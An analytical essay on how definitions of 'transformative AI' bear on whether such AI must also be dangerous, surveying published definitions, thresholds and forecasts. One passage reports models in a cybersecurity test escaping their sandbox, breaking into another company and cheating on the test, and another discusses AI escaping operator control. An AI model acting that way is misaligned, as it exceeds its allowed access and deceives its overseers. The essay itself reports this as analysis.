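# Defining "transformative" AI precisely enough to say whether it must also be dangerous

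## What the dual-use claim says and why it needs a definition

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence whose effects would be comparable to those of the agricultural or industrial revolution. People commonly hope that it will cure cancers and fear that it will help someone make a biological weapon. Both tasks require deep knowledge of biology. Many arguments about catastrophic risk assume that any AI able to cure cancers could also help make such a weapon. Whether that is true depends a good deal on what "transformative" and "dangerous" mean.

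People who work on biological security often mention AI's benefits and dangers together. RAND, an American research organisation, did so when introducing its podcast episode *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026). Dawn Bloxwich, whose team at Google DeepMind investigates suspicious use of the company's models, went further in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), saying that the information behind a bioweapon is also behind an antidote or a vaccine. In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), OpenAI listed some of the abilities that serve both purposes, including predicting chemical reactions and guiding laboratory experiments. It repeated the point in *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026), shortly after introducing a model for drug discovery.

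These statements are good evidence that the two jobs draw on the same knowledge, but weaker evidence that whatever is enough for one job is enough for the other. For example, a person can know enough chemistry to teach it without being able to run a chemical plant.

The dual-use claim is the stronger idea that any AI able to do a transformative task is also able to do a dangerous one. A task is transformative if an AI able to do it counts as transformative. A task is dangerous if its completion, by an AI or by a person it helps, could cause a catastrophe. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) reasons in the opposite direction, from danger to benefit, noting that a system able to identify a harmful biological mechanism can also be able to identify a therapy. That could be true even if many therapy-finding systems were harmless, so it does not establish the dual-use claim.

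If the dual-use claim is true, nobody can have the benefits of transformative AI without also having something dangerous, so safety has to come from the AI's goals or from the controls around it. If the claim is false, developers could in principle build the useful abilities without the dangerous ones. *Bounded AI might be viable*, an essay Mateusz wrote at the research group Convergence Analysis in early 2025, proposes doing this.

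### Versions of the claim

People who disagree about the dual-use claim sometimes have different versions of it in mind. The weakest version is that each transformative system can do some dangerous task, though perhaps not the same one. A much stronger version, that each can do every dangerous task, is hard to believe. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 primer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), Carter Musheno notes that an AI may explain uranium enrichment without supplying centrifuges or fissile material. And an AI that cured cancers might be no help to someone attacking a power grid. The weakest version is sufficient for most arguments about catastrophe, since one route to catastrophe is enough.

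The claim might cover every system anyone could build, or only those that current methods produce. Peter Barnett and Jeremy Gillen argue in *Misalignment and Catastrophe* (2024) that AIs capable of large-scale scientific research will probably pursue unwanted goals, with catastrophic results, but they restrict the argument to the current trajectory of AI development.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares also base their argument on current methods in *What if AI companies only deploy their AIs for non-dangerous actions?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They consider an AI that only talks and is meant to persuade the world's politicians to ban dangerous AI development. To succeed with wary listeners, they argue, it would have to predict people's reactions in detail and use those predictions to bring about an unlikely result, which takes reasoning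 at least as general as a human's. In their view, because developers grow such systems through training, they cannot design that reasoning to work only on politicians. The AI could apply it to any other problem, including how to escape its operators' control. They compare this to an AI trained to drive red cars, which will also be able to drive blue ones.

The argument depends heavily on the step about training, which could fail if someone found a way to build or prune AI more selectively. Pruning has made some progress. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes "machine unlearning", which suppresses a model's abilities in chosen high-risk areas. This makes models safer but sacrifices some good uses of the same abilities. That loss is mild evidence for the dual-use claim, though a better technique might reduce it.

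Dangerous cases also differ in who does the harm. In misuse, a person sets out to cause harm and the AI helps. In other cases, the AI takes the harmful action itself, against the wishes of the people running it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts biological weapons under malicious use and loss of control under malfunctions. According to CSIS, a model that helps a malicious user is dangerous without being misaligned, because it behaves as its user intends. The primer also describes a case of the second kind. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in a cybersecurity test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into another company, Hugging Face, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test.

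In *ASI existential risk* (2025), Michael Nielsen, a researcher at the Astera Institute, argues that people make too much of the distinction between an AI that helps a person do harm and one that does harm on its own. He holds that deep understanding of reality is "intrinsically dual use". Quantum mechanics, for example, led to semiconductors and much of modern biomedicine, and it also helped lead to nuclear weapons. On this view the danger lies in the power that AI confers, whoever uses it. That is a serious point about risk, but Nielsen is discussing superintelligence, AI that outperforms people at virtually every cognitive task, and the argument doesn't carry over to an AI that is good at only a few things. For such an AI it matters a lot who does the harm, because an AI acting alone has to supply the planning, the laboratory work and the motive, all of which a person can supply when the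 AI is only helping.

Both kinds of harm still concern what an AI is able to do. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) separates a system's capabilities from its propensities, meaning its tendencies to use them. An AI could therefore have the capabilities that the dual-use claim describes and never hurt anyone.

### What "can do" leaves open

Whether an AI can do a task depends partly on its tools, the time available and the user's skill. Mateusz distinguishes the model from the joint system that people build around it, where extra software can widen what the model can do and monitoring can narrow it. Laboratory equipment is an important case. Weapons work has long required hands-on skills that are hard to learn outside a professional laboratory, and *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) raises the possibility that AI connected to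 automated laboratories could let untrusted people get around that barrier.

The abilities researchers find in a model also depend on how much effort they put into looking. They often have to improve the prompts or train the model further before an ability appears. One success shows that a system can do a task, but repeated failures may only mean that nobody tried the right method. According to the 2025 Singapore Consensus, tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability. Anyone who offers a useful, harmless AI as a counterexample to the dual-use claim therefore cannot yet rely on tests to show that it is harmless.

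Safeguards can also make the same abilities available to some users and not others. OpenAI trains its models to give the general public only high-level answers about sensitive biology, while it works on fuller access for vetted institutions. Nielsen doubts that such barriers will last, and cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars of extra training made an open model far more helpful with pandemic agents.

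A fair test has to use the same conditions for both tasks. If the AI gets every tool for the cancer work and faces every filter on the weapons work, the dual-use claim will look false only because the conditions differ. Yudkowsky and Soares complain of a "shell game" in which people imagine an AI that only writes mathematical proofs when the subject is danger, and one with hardly any limits when the subject is benefit. The most useful reading of "can do" is what the AI could do with ordinary tools, serious effort and its safeguards switched off, for both tasks. How well safeguards keep an ability from being a threat is a separate question.

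### A picture with thresholds

A simple formal reconstruction of the claim helps show where the disagreement is, though none of the authors above states the claim in quite this form.

Suppose that ability is a single number, and that an AI can do the transformative task once its ability reaches a threshold T and the dangerous task once it reaches a threshold D. The dual-use claim is then that D ≤ T. If there are several dangerous tasks, the weak version of the claim is that at least one of their thresholds is at or below T, and the strong version is that all of them are.

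If D is higher than T, AIs between the two are useful but not yet dangerous. Joe Carlsmith, in *AI for AI safety*, calls a zone of this sort a "sweet spot". AIs in it could greatly improve safety, if people managed to draw that ability out, but could not disempower humanity, given the countermeasures in place. D therefore depends partly on the world's defences, and better defences would raise it. Carlsmith does not assume that people will get to use such a zone or stay in it for long. Slow progress would not create one if D is lower than T, because AI would still reach D first.

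One commenter on *AI for AI safety* called the single number an oversimplification, though a reasonable one for a toy model. It is a limitation here because it excludes systems that are strong in one ability and weak in another, which might be counterexamples to the claim.

If ability has several dimensions, an AI has a score on each, and these scores make up its profile. The dual-use claim is then that every profile sufficient for the transformative task is also sufficient for a dangerous one. In an invented example with two abilities scored out of 10, the transformative task needs a score of 8 in biology, while the dangerous task needs 6 in biology and 5 in planning.

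| Biology | Planning | Can do the transformative task? | Can do the dangerous task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 2 | yes | no |
| 9 | 6 | yes | yes |
| 7 | 6 | no | yes |
| 7 | 2 | no | no |

The AI at (9, 2) is a counterexample to the claim, even though the dangerous task requires less biology than the transformative one. The AI at (7, 6) is dangerous without being transformative, so things could be worse than the claim implies.

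A defender of the claim could reply that curing cancers also takes planning. *Silicon meets DNA*, in the Hindustan Times, notes that developing a drug involves many different tasks, from finding a target to designing a molecule with the right properties. If the transformative task needs biology 8 and planning 5, every AI that can do it can also do the dangerous task, so the claim holds.

Or the defender could say that nobody knows how to build the AI at (9, 2). Suppose training always brings planning to within three points of biology. Then any AI that scores 8 in biology scores at least 5 in planning. The claim would hold for AI built by current methods but not for all possible AI. Researchers can measure whether abilities rise together like this.

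Another reply is that a person can supply the planning. Someone with planning 7 and little biology, working with the AI at (9, 2), has everything the dangerous task requires, so the example refutes the claim about an AI acting alone but not the claim about misuse. CSIS compares this to a ladder on which people already have some rungs and AI adds some of the missing ones. Someone who already had biology 7 and planning 7 would gain nothing, at least in this simple picture, which is why the primer's question is what a model adds to the tools a person already has.

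The most similar published picture is Mateusz's, which has a space of all capabilities and two boundaries, one where combinations of abilities start to deliver much of the benefit of superintelligence and one where they start to create catastrophic risk. The hope is to build AI in the "Goldilocks Zone" between them. Mateusz concedes that in many fields, including medical research, the beneficial abilities are hard to separate from the damaging ones. In one of the essay's examples, a laboratory assistant that searches for drugs must be good at reading the literature and designing experiments, and must not be good at persuasion or at copying itself to other computers. Those limits would help against an AI acting on its own, but much less against a chemist with bad intentions, because the assistant could still do the chemistry.

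The AI at (9, 2) would usually be called narrow, meaning good at tasks in one field, while a general AI is good at tasks in many. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that narrow AI can be transformative. Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in the 1990s, was harmless but did very little for the economy. Mateusz answers with AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which has brought important benefits and will not cause an existential catastrophe on its own. Neither example settles whether narrow AI can be transformative. AlphaFold shows that a narrow system can be very useful, but an industrial revolution would require a much larger effect.

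Narrow AI systems may also be dangerous. Sandbrink (2023) distinguished language models, which could lower the barriers to biological misuse, from specialised biological design tools, which extend what already sophisticated groups can do. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* reported a similar worry about programs that search for medicines. It also included a caution from Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar, that past weapons programmes often failed to do in practice what looked possible in theory.

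### How a definition can spoil the claim

The discussion so far has assumed a threshold above which AI counts as transformative. The definition of transformative AI sets that threshold, and a badly chosen definition can determine whether the dual-use claim is true before anyone has examined an AI.

One problem is that a definition can assume the danger. If AI counts as transformative because it provides decisive weapons, then transformative AI is dangerous by definition, and AI that cures cancer is left out. One branch of Holden Karnofsky's 2016 definition, in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, has this problem because it covers autonomous weapons. Definitions based on a pivotal act, an action with AI large enough to stop anyone else from later causing a catastrophe with AI, could have a similar problem if the act involves overpowering other people.

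A definition can also be too weak. Open Philanthropy, the funder for which Karnofsky was writing, later published a note explaining that by "transformative" it meant something far larger than the usual talk of "transformative technologies" or a "4th industrial revolution". If changing one field of science were enough, AlphaFold would qualify and the dual-use claim would be false. But this wouldn't matter to people worried about catastrophe, because the claim they rely on concerns much more powerful systems.

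An effect definition of transformative AI specifies what must happen in the world for AI to count as transformative, while a capability definition specifies what a system must be able to do, whether or not anyone uses it that way. The entry *Transformative AI* on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, defines the term by effects, in contrast to "superintelligent AI" and "artificial general intelligence", which refer to abilities.

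But effects depend on adoption as well as ability. Suppose two countries have the same cancer-curing AI, but only in the first do regulators approve its drugs and hospitals buy them. The AI has the same profile and is equally dangerous in both countries, yet only the first is transformed. Millions of modest AIs doing clerical work could also together transform an economy, even though none of them could do anything dangerous. Under an effect definition, then, no fixed set of scores marks the transformative threshold, so it can't be compared with the danger threshold without assuming how people will use the AI.

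Capability definitions avoid this problem but have others. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gives one in *The Adolescence of Technology*. The AI he defines is more skilled than the most capable humans, can use every interface open to a person working virtually, and can carry out tasks that take days or weeks. Testers could check much of that list before the economy had changed at all. The definition is so broad that the dual-use claim follows from it with very little argument, at least for any dangerous task that a person could do or direct from a keyboard. That leaves open whether a narrower AI could bring the same benefits.

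### Three checks for a definition

These problems suggest three things to check in any definition of transformative AI. The first is how it treats economic impact (changes in output and work), scientific impact (changes in the rate of discovery) and strategic impact (changes in who has power over whom). An AI can have one kind of impact without the others. One that qualifies as transformative by doing office work may have very different capabilities from those that would make an AI dangerous, while a definition based on strategic power may already include danger.

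A definition should also let people test whether an AI is transformative before its effects arrive. If regulators have to wait for a new industrial revolution to find out, they will be too late to ask for safeguards.

The last step is to check whether the definition implies the dual-use claim, and if so, which version of the claim. Often the claim will follow only with an extra premise, such as that curing cancers requires long-range planning, or that training never produces a system that is brilliant at biology but bad at planning. The dispute is then about that premise, which evidence about real systems can support or undermine.

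## 2016 to 2022: comparison with the industrial revolution

In May 2016 Open Philanthropy was planning to make the risks of advanced AI a major priority, and Karnofsky had to explain what kind of AI it had in mind. A funder choosing between causes wants to know how many people each one affects and how deeply. Karnofsky also asked whether a cause's most extreme outcome could rank with the most significant developments in history, such as the agricultural and industrial revolutions. He thought that for most causes it could not, but that there was a serious possibility it could for AI.

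The existing terms didn't suit this purpose, because each compares a machine with a human mind. A superintelligence has to beat people at almost everything, an artificial general intelligence has to manage any intellectual task a person can, and a "high-level machine intelligence" has to carry out most professions at least as well as a typical person. An AI might change the world as much as the steam engine did without meeting any of these definitions. Karnofsky imagined one that sped up a few very important sciences but was limited elsewhere, and another that made surveillance far easier by reducing the labour of interpreting data, though whether the second counted as transformative would depend on the details.

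He included such systems for two reasons. Their benefits and risks could differ from those of superintelligence and still deserve attention. They also mattered to his forecast. He gave transformative AI at least a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years, partly because there seemed to be many routes to it, some of which did not involve copying most of what a brain does.

This choice makes the dual-use claim harder to defend. The claim is about every transformative AI, so each kind of AI that counts as transformative is a possible counterexample. If "transformative" covered only superintelligence, the claim would need little argument, since such an AI would presumably also be better than people at designing weapons. The claim is much less obvious for an AI that is brilliant at materials science and poor at everything else.

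### Two definitions

Karnofsky's short definition, which he called rough and conceptual, is that transformative AI brings about a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. His detailed definition counts AI as transformative if it fits at least one of three descriptions:

- **Science:** AI systems that could do everything human scientists need to do, without human help, to develop some other technology, which eventually gets the main credit for a transition on that scale.
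- **Labour:** AI systems that could do the tasks making up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or work earning over 50% of world wages, unaided and at about the cost of employing people.
- **AI-centred technology:** surveillance, autonomous weapons or some other technology built around AI that itself becomes the main driver of such a transition.

Karnofsky expected that anything meeting the detailed definition would quite likely meet the short one, but he admitted that neither strictly implies the other. If AI could do most jobs cheaply but every government banned it from the workplace, it would fit the labour branch without causing a transition. Conversely, suppose AI helps human scientists, who remain indispensable, to discover a very cheap source of energy that transforms the world. The AI meets the short definition because it set off the transition. But it fits none of the three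 branches of the detailed definition, because it needed human help, it can't do most jobs, and the main driver is the energy source.

The short definition and the AI-centred branch define transformative AI by its effects, and the labour branch defines it by its capabilities. The science branch uses both criteria, because the AI only has to be capable of the research, while the resulting technology has to change the world.

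### AI that does the work of scientists

An AI can qualify under the science branch only through some other technology, so whether it must be dangerous depends a lot on which technology that is. Later in the same post, Karnofsky listed developments that might in principle be transformative, including a dramatically better ability to modify the human body and brain, extremely cheap and clean energy, radically improved manufacturing, and a social science good enough to change how people think and live.

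The dual-use claim looks strong for biology, since an AI that could redesign the workings of the body would probably have the knowledge to damage them in many ways. It also looks strong for social science, whose methods could serve a dictator. In manufacturing, much of the danger would come from the product, since a machine that can make almost anything cheaply can make weapons cheaply. Energy is the best place to look for a counterexample. An AI that designed a much better solar cell might have no knowledge useful for making bombs or viruses, although one that designed a new kind of reactor might also be able to help someone produce material for a bomb.

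A defender of the claim could point to the requirement that the AI work unaided. To replace every scientist on a solar project, it would have to choose problems, plan experiments and recover from failures over a long period. Yudkowsky and Soares would say that this kind of reasoning can't be confined to solar cells. Karnofsky included the requirement because he wanted to separate such systems clearly from the AI of 2016. He thought human scientists might well keep working with them, and that together they could be faster than the AI alone. But the requirement also excludes some of the safest candidates, such as an AI that does part of the research while people direct the work. Karnofsky kept the requirement in his later idea of PASTA, AI that can automate all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology.

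The science branch can be only partly tested in advance. Testers could find out whether an AI can run a whole research programme, but not whether the resulting technology will "ultimately" be credited with a new industrial revolution, which is a judgement for historians. The branch also doesn't directly cover jobs or power, so it includes economic and strategic impact only when that comes from what the AI invents.

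### AI that does most jobs

The labour branch is much easier to test. Researchers could take a sample of the jobs people held in 2016, see which ones AI can do without help, and compare the cost of using AI with the cost of human workers. Without a fixed date, AI might never reach a majority of jobs, because people would move into new ones as AI took the old ones.

The branch contains two tests, one for jobs and one for wages, and they can give different results because pay is so uneven. Suppose the world had 100 full-time workers, 60 earning $1 an hour and 40 earning $4. An AI that replaced the 60 would do most of the jobs but only 27% of the work measured by wages ($60 out of $220), while one that replaced the other 40 would do 73%. Either AI would be transformative under this branch, but they might have very different abilities. If the low-paid jobs were mostly harvesting, cleaning and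 driving, an AI could do them without knowing any chemistry. The better-paid group would probably include engineers, doctors and programmers, and an AI that could replace them would be closer to being able to do something dangerous.

Karnofsky also wrote of "AI systems" in the plural, so separate machines for picking fruit, driving lorries and stacking shelves could together meet the majority threshold, even if each did only one of these tasks. The labour branch therefore does not imply the dual-use claim.

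The claim needs an extra premise, and Karnofsky supplied something close to one. He thought an AI with such broad abilities would probably be far better than people in some areas, and would therefore be likely to fit one of the other branches too. Whether that is right depends on how developers come to build such an AI. Karnofsky described one view in which each kind of intellectual work, such as reading scientific papers or designing experiments, needs its own algorithms, and progress requires a very large number of specialised insights. In the other view he described, a few general methods bring rapid progress on many kinds of work at once. In 2016 he regarded the question as open, and saw the recent successes of deep learning as some evidence for general methods.

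The dual-use claim is much more plausible if general methods prevail over specialized ones, because a developer who sets out to automate office work then also gets a system that is fairly good at chemistry. The evidence has since shifted a long way toward general methods. Large language models can write software, prove theorems and answer questions about biology, and nobody had to invent a separate algorithm for each task.

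### AI that drives the transition itself

The AI-centred branch comes close to making the dual-use claim true by definition, because it covers autonomous weapons. Surveillance that changed civilisation as much as the industrial revolution did would also be dangerous, since it would give whoever controlled it enormous power over everyone else. In terms of the earlier thresholds, D can't be higher than T for either example, because D and T belong to the same task.

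It is only close because the branch also covers any "other AI-centric technology". A cheap household robot or an excellent AI tutor could qualify without being a weapon if it changed the world enough.

Where the claim holds under this branch, it isn't very informative. People who worry about dual use want to know whether an AI built for good purposes would also be dangerous, and the danger of weapons doesn't answer that. It would be a mistake to establish the claim for autonomous weapons and then apply it to AI that does medical research, even though both are "transformative" in Karnofsky's sense.

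Of the three branches, this one covers strategic impact best but is the hardest to test early, because nobody could confirm that a weapon had driven a transition until the transition had happened.

### How large a transition

Luke Muehlhauser, who worked with Karnofsky at Open Philanthropy, charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history to show how large a change Karnofsky's comparison implied. The data came from a personal project Muehlhauser did in 2017, and *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?* explains what each measure stands for.

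| Measure | What it stands for | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy at birth | Physical health | Probably 25 to 30 years before industrialisation; the global peak by 2000 was about 36 years higher |
| Economic output per person | Economic well-being | $90 to $200 a year until 1800; $6,539 in 2000 (in 1990 international dollars) |
| Extreme poverty | Economic well-being | Nearly everyone for nearly all of history, then a steep fall |
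| Energy captured per person | Power to get things done | A very slow rise until just after 1800, then a very fast one |
| War-making capacity | Technological power | Earlier differences are tiny beside the modern rise |
| Share of people living in a democracy | Political freedom | 0.69% in 1800, then a steep rise |

Muehlhauser found no usable long-run data on happiness or social ties, and thought it plausible that the industrial revolution was not the main cause of the change. But the size of the change is hard to dispute. By his estimate the Black Death killed nearly 10% of the world's population, yet it did not lastingly alter the trends on his charts, and neither did the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars. This is slightly at odds with Karnofsky's post, which gave as one example of transformative AI a system that sped up science as much as the Scientific Revolution had, because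 faster science has very little effect on Muehlhauser's charts until it changes how people live.

An AI that cured every cancer and did nothing else, the standard example of a beneficial AI, would not be transformative by the measures in the charts. Muehlhauser calculated that a universal cure would add 2.83 years to life expectancy in the United States, and less elsewhere. That is about 8% of the rise in life expectancy since industrialisation. Life expectancy is one of the six measures, and he expected the effect on some of the others to be negligible. Even if such an AI were harmless, it would not refute the dual-use claim.

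Muehlhauser included war-making capacity on a list of good things because he expected destructive power to go with other kinds of technological power. A society that can send bombs to the other side of the world in hours can also send goods there, and one that can mass-produce chemical and biological weapons has probably discovered how to make fertiliser and penicillin, or soon will. This is historical evidence that useful and dangerous abilities occur together. However, it concerns whole societies, which contain chemists, generals and factory managers, and a single AI might have the skills of only one of them. Muehlhauser also infers useful abilities from dangerous ones, while the dual-use claim requires the reverse inference.

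A transformation can also be a disaster. Muehlhauser considered what might produce a "reverse industrial revolution", and guessed that he would start to worry seriously about a catastrophe that killed 15% of the world's population, then about 1.1 billion people. He got this figure by multiplying the combined toll of the First World War and the 1918 influenza, about 4.1%, by four and rounding down, and he called the choice somewhat arbitrary. Karnofsky's short definition doesn't require the transition to be good. An AI whose only large effect was to kill a few billion people would satisfy it, so autonomous weapons aren't the only way a dangerous AI could count as transformative.

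The comparison is little help as an early warning. Historians usually date the industrial revolution in Britain to about 1760–1830, while many of the global curves bend between about 1800 and 1880. Muehlhauser partly allowed for this by saying that AI developments might "lock in" the impact well before it arrived, just as the effects of the industrial revolution may have been more or less guaranteed by 1810. But an observer in 1810 would have had trouble knowing that. Later writers looked for something easier to measure, such as Ajeya Cotra's test of a tenfold increase in economic growth.

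### Smaller and looser definitions

Other researchers soon used the same term for less extreme changes. *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018), a research agenda from the University of Oxford, defined transformative AI as advanced AI that could lead to radical changes in welfare, wealth or power. Dafoe placed this between the mundane reorganisation of industries and "revolutionary impacts" on the scale Karnofsky had in mind. He acknowledged that a wider concept could distract people from the largest effects, but it would also keep researchers alert to developments that look small at first. He noted that it took about ten years from the discovery of penicillin for anyone to produce a compelling demonstration and for a major funder to see its worth.

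Because Dafoe joined the three kinds of change with "or", an AI could be transformative by changing power alone. This brings strategic impact into the definition, but it doesn't settle whether the AI is dangerous. Dafoe listed robust totalitarianism and nuclear war among the catastrophes that advanced AI might cause, but he also thought AI could make democratic governments more accountable, which would be a large change in power too. A footnote links the definition to danger more directly by describing "advanced AI" as systems substantially more capable "(and dangerous)" than those of 2018. Taken literally, this makes every transformative AI more dangerous than the 2018 systems. But those systems were not very dangerous, so an AI could be more dangerous than they were and still be far from able to cause a catastrophe.

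A survey report by Baobao Zhang and Dafoe (2019), *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends*, returned to the scale of the industrial revolution, describing AI systems whose long-term impacts may be as profound. The words "long-term" and "may" make this almost impossible to test, because a lack of impact so far does not contradict it. When Zhang and Dafoe polled 2,000 American adults about future AI, they asked instead about high-level machine intelligence, which they defined by the tasks that machines could do better than a typical person.

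The political scientist Michael Horowitz defined transformative AI by its capabilities in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018). He arranged AI on a scale from narrow programs such as AlphaGo, which only plays the board game Go, to superintelligence. Transformative AI lies somewhere in the middle, able to go beyond a narrow task but not superintelligent. Testers could apply this definition without waiting to see the AI's effects, but the bar is very low. A chatbot of the early 2020s that could translate, summarise and write passable poems had already gone beyond a narrow task, and it could hardly have caused a catastrophe. So the dual-use claim is probably false on this definition, but only because the definition is too weak.

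Horowitz's wider argument is more useful here than the definition. He thought it plausible that the most important military uses of AI would not be "dual use" in the ordinary sense, because militaries would have to develop them through their own research rather than simply adapt civilian products. If so, a civilian AI could be very capable and still lack some military abilities. This counts against the strongest version of the dual-use claim but not the weakest.

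He also stressed that a technology's strategic effects depend on how people use it, so examining the technology alone is not enough to predict them. The British navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 and at first used its planes mainly as spotters for battleships. The Japanese and American navies used carriers as mobile airfields and transformed naval warfare.

### Irreversible change and its levels

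In *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI* (2019), Ross Gruetzemacher and Jess Whittlestone tried to clarify the existing definitions. They complained that it was unclear what would count as transformative under these definitions, or how the definitions related to one another. Even Karnofsky left readers to decide what "comparable to the industrial revolution" meant.

They concluded that the various uses had irreversibility in common, meaning that a transformative technology changes some important part of society in a way that people can't, in practice, undo. One cause is lock-in, where a technology becomes so widespread that switching to another is extremely difficult. Their example is the QWERTY keyboard, patented in 1878, which remains standard although many people think there are better arrangements of the keys. But a change can be very hard to reverse without being very important,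 as with the keyboard, so irreversibility can't be the whole definition. They also considered how much of society a change reaches, how basic the affected parts of life are, and how large and sudden the change is.

The 2019 paper had two main levels, and the version published in 2022 had three. Karnofsky's transformative AI corresponds to the highest of them.

| Level | What separates it from the others | Historical comparison | Possible AI example |
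|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative | Practically irreversible change, mostly in one important domain | Nuclear weapons | Drone swarms in warfare |
| Transformative | The change reaches most of society | Electricity, the internal combustion engine | Learning algorithms in use across most industries |
| Radically transformative | The change is also extreme enough to show up in measures of human progress | The agricultural and industrial revolutions | One system able to do a large share of all economically useful work |

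Nuclear weapons suddenly, fundamentally and permanently changed how great powers decide whether to fight each other. But Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone judged their impact much less general than that of electricity or steam power, which changed how people worked and lived almost everywhere. Of Muehlhauser's six measures, only war-making capacity directly reflects nuclear weapons. A technology can therefore have an extreme strategic impact and a small economic one, so a government that looked for transformative AI only in economic statistics could miss a system with as much strategic impact as nuclear weapons.

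The dual-use claim is probably false at the narrow level. Drone swarms fit the claim, but the narrow level also includes lasting changes to fields such as education or medicine. A universal cure for cancer, which was too small to count on Muehlhauser's scale, would probably qualify because it would change medicine permanently. The AI that found it might be dangerous, but the definition doesn't require that, and an AI that permanently changed how children learn to read would be even less likely to be dangerous.

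It is unclear whether AI at the middle level must be dangerous. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone warned that severe cases of merely transformative AI could lead to catastrophe, especially by making biotechnology or nuclear weapons more dangerous. That shows some such systems could be dangerous, but not that all of them must be. The answer depends largely on whether one general system spreads through the economy, as electricity did, or thousands of separate programs each change one industry.

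The claim is strongest at the radical level, because a single system that could do most economically useful work would very likely be able to do something catastrophic. But Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone also put "comprehensive AI services" at this level. This is the researcher Eric Drexler's idea of many specialised services that together do what a general AI would. Each service could be harmless on its own, but a person with access to all of them could get help with chemistry from one and planning from another. The claim might therefore be true of the services together even if it is false of each one individually.

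Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone observed that radical change in the past always followed a merely transformative invention, such as domesticated plants or steam power, and they thought radically transformative AI was very unlikely to arrive without such a warning. If they are right, and if some merely transformative AI could cause a catastrophe, the danger could come well before the largest benefits.

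People still use all these meanings. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the AI Hype*, a later report for policymakers, lists definitions ranging from effects that AI already has to a new industrial revolution. Levels make it easier to say which meaning someone has in mind, but they don't help much with classifying a particular AI. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone conceded that nobody can be certain which systems belong at which level, because the levels describe effects, and a system that looks merely transformative could turn out to be radically transformative. Dafoe had similarly argued that the first domesticated plants and steam engines would not have looked revolutionary to most people.

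## From 2019: economic growth and the share of work automated

Comparisons with the industrial revolution leave each reader to judge how large a change must be to count as transformative. From 2019, several researchers tried to replace that judgement with a number. Some used the share of human work that AI could take over, and others used the rate of economic growth. Their tests differ greatly in what they require, which matters for the dual-use claim because an AI that can do nearly everything is much more likely to be dangerous than one that can do a lot of paperwork.

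### Half of economically useful work

*Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) defined transformative AI as AI that significantly transforms society by replacing humans in at least 50% of economically useful work. They noted that researchers had not agreed how much change should count, so the 50% threshold is a choice rather than a finding. The definition resembles Karnofsky's jobs criterion but counts tasks instead of whole jobs. If AI can do half of what lawyers do, that half counts, even if every lawyer stays employed.

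In the summer of 2018 they surveyed people at three AI conferences and received 164 complete responses. The questions never mentioned "transformative AI". They asked when AI would be able to do a given share of the tasks that people then did for pay, at least as well as a typical person. For the larger shares they asked about both many narrow systems covering the tasks between them and a single "broadly capable" system. These are the median answers for when the chance would reach 50%, in years from 2018:

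| Share of paid tasks | Many systems together | One system |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | not asked |
| 90% | 25 | 32.5 |
| 99% | 50 | 50 |

The respondents therefore expected several years in which separate programs could together do 90% of paid work but no single system could. During those years, the economy could be highly automated even though each program had only a few abilities. But this forecast dates from 2018, and much of the progress since then has come from general models. Gruetzemacher and colleagues left out the case of one system doing 50% of paid work because they didn't think a broadly capable system would stop at that level. If they were right, the best candidates for AI that is both transformative and safe are collections of narrow programs.

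The share of tasks automated also depends on which year's tasks are counted. Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal (2024), in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, pointed out that people have probably already automated over 80% of the tasks workers did in 1800. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* deals with this by fixing a date, as Karnofsky did, and weights each cognitive task by what people earned doing it in 2020. The report counts AI as able to "readily" do a task if adapting the work to the AI would be profitable and would take a willing organisation less than a year. This excludes impressive demonstrations that nobody could put to use, but doesn't require anyone to have adopted the AI yet.

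Others have chosen much higher shares. The investor Vinod Khosla proposed 80% of the tasks in 80% of jobs, which is 64% of all tasks if the jobs are equal in size. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) requires AI that enables machines to do every economically valuable task better than humans, without help.

The dual-use claim follows from the definition alone only if the threshold is higher than the share of paid work that is not dangerous. Suppose that dangerous tasks, such as designing pathogens or breaking into power grids, make up 2% of paid work. AI could then do up to 98% of paid work without being able to do any of them. Thresholds of 50% and 64% are far below that, so AI could meet them and still be harmless. To meet a threshold of 100%, AI would have to be able to do a dangerous task as long as somebody is paid to do one, and governments do pay people to design weapons.

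A real AI that met the 50% threshold could probably do some of the dangerous 2% of tasks, because many of them need the same skills as ordinary chemistry or programming. But that conclusion depends on an assumption about how skills overlap, which isn't part of the threshold.

### A tenfold acceleration

Ajeya Cotra, Karnofsky's colleague at Open Philanthropy, kept the industrial revolution as the standard but expressed it as a growth rate. Cotra's 2020 draft report, often called Bio Anchors, defined transformative AI as software with at least as profound an impact on the world's trajectory as the industrial revolution. Gross world product, the value of everything the world economy produces in a year, grew by roughly 0.1% a year before 1700 and roughly 1% a year after 1850. By analogy, transformative AI would speed growth up another ten times, from today's 2–3% a year to 20–30%.

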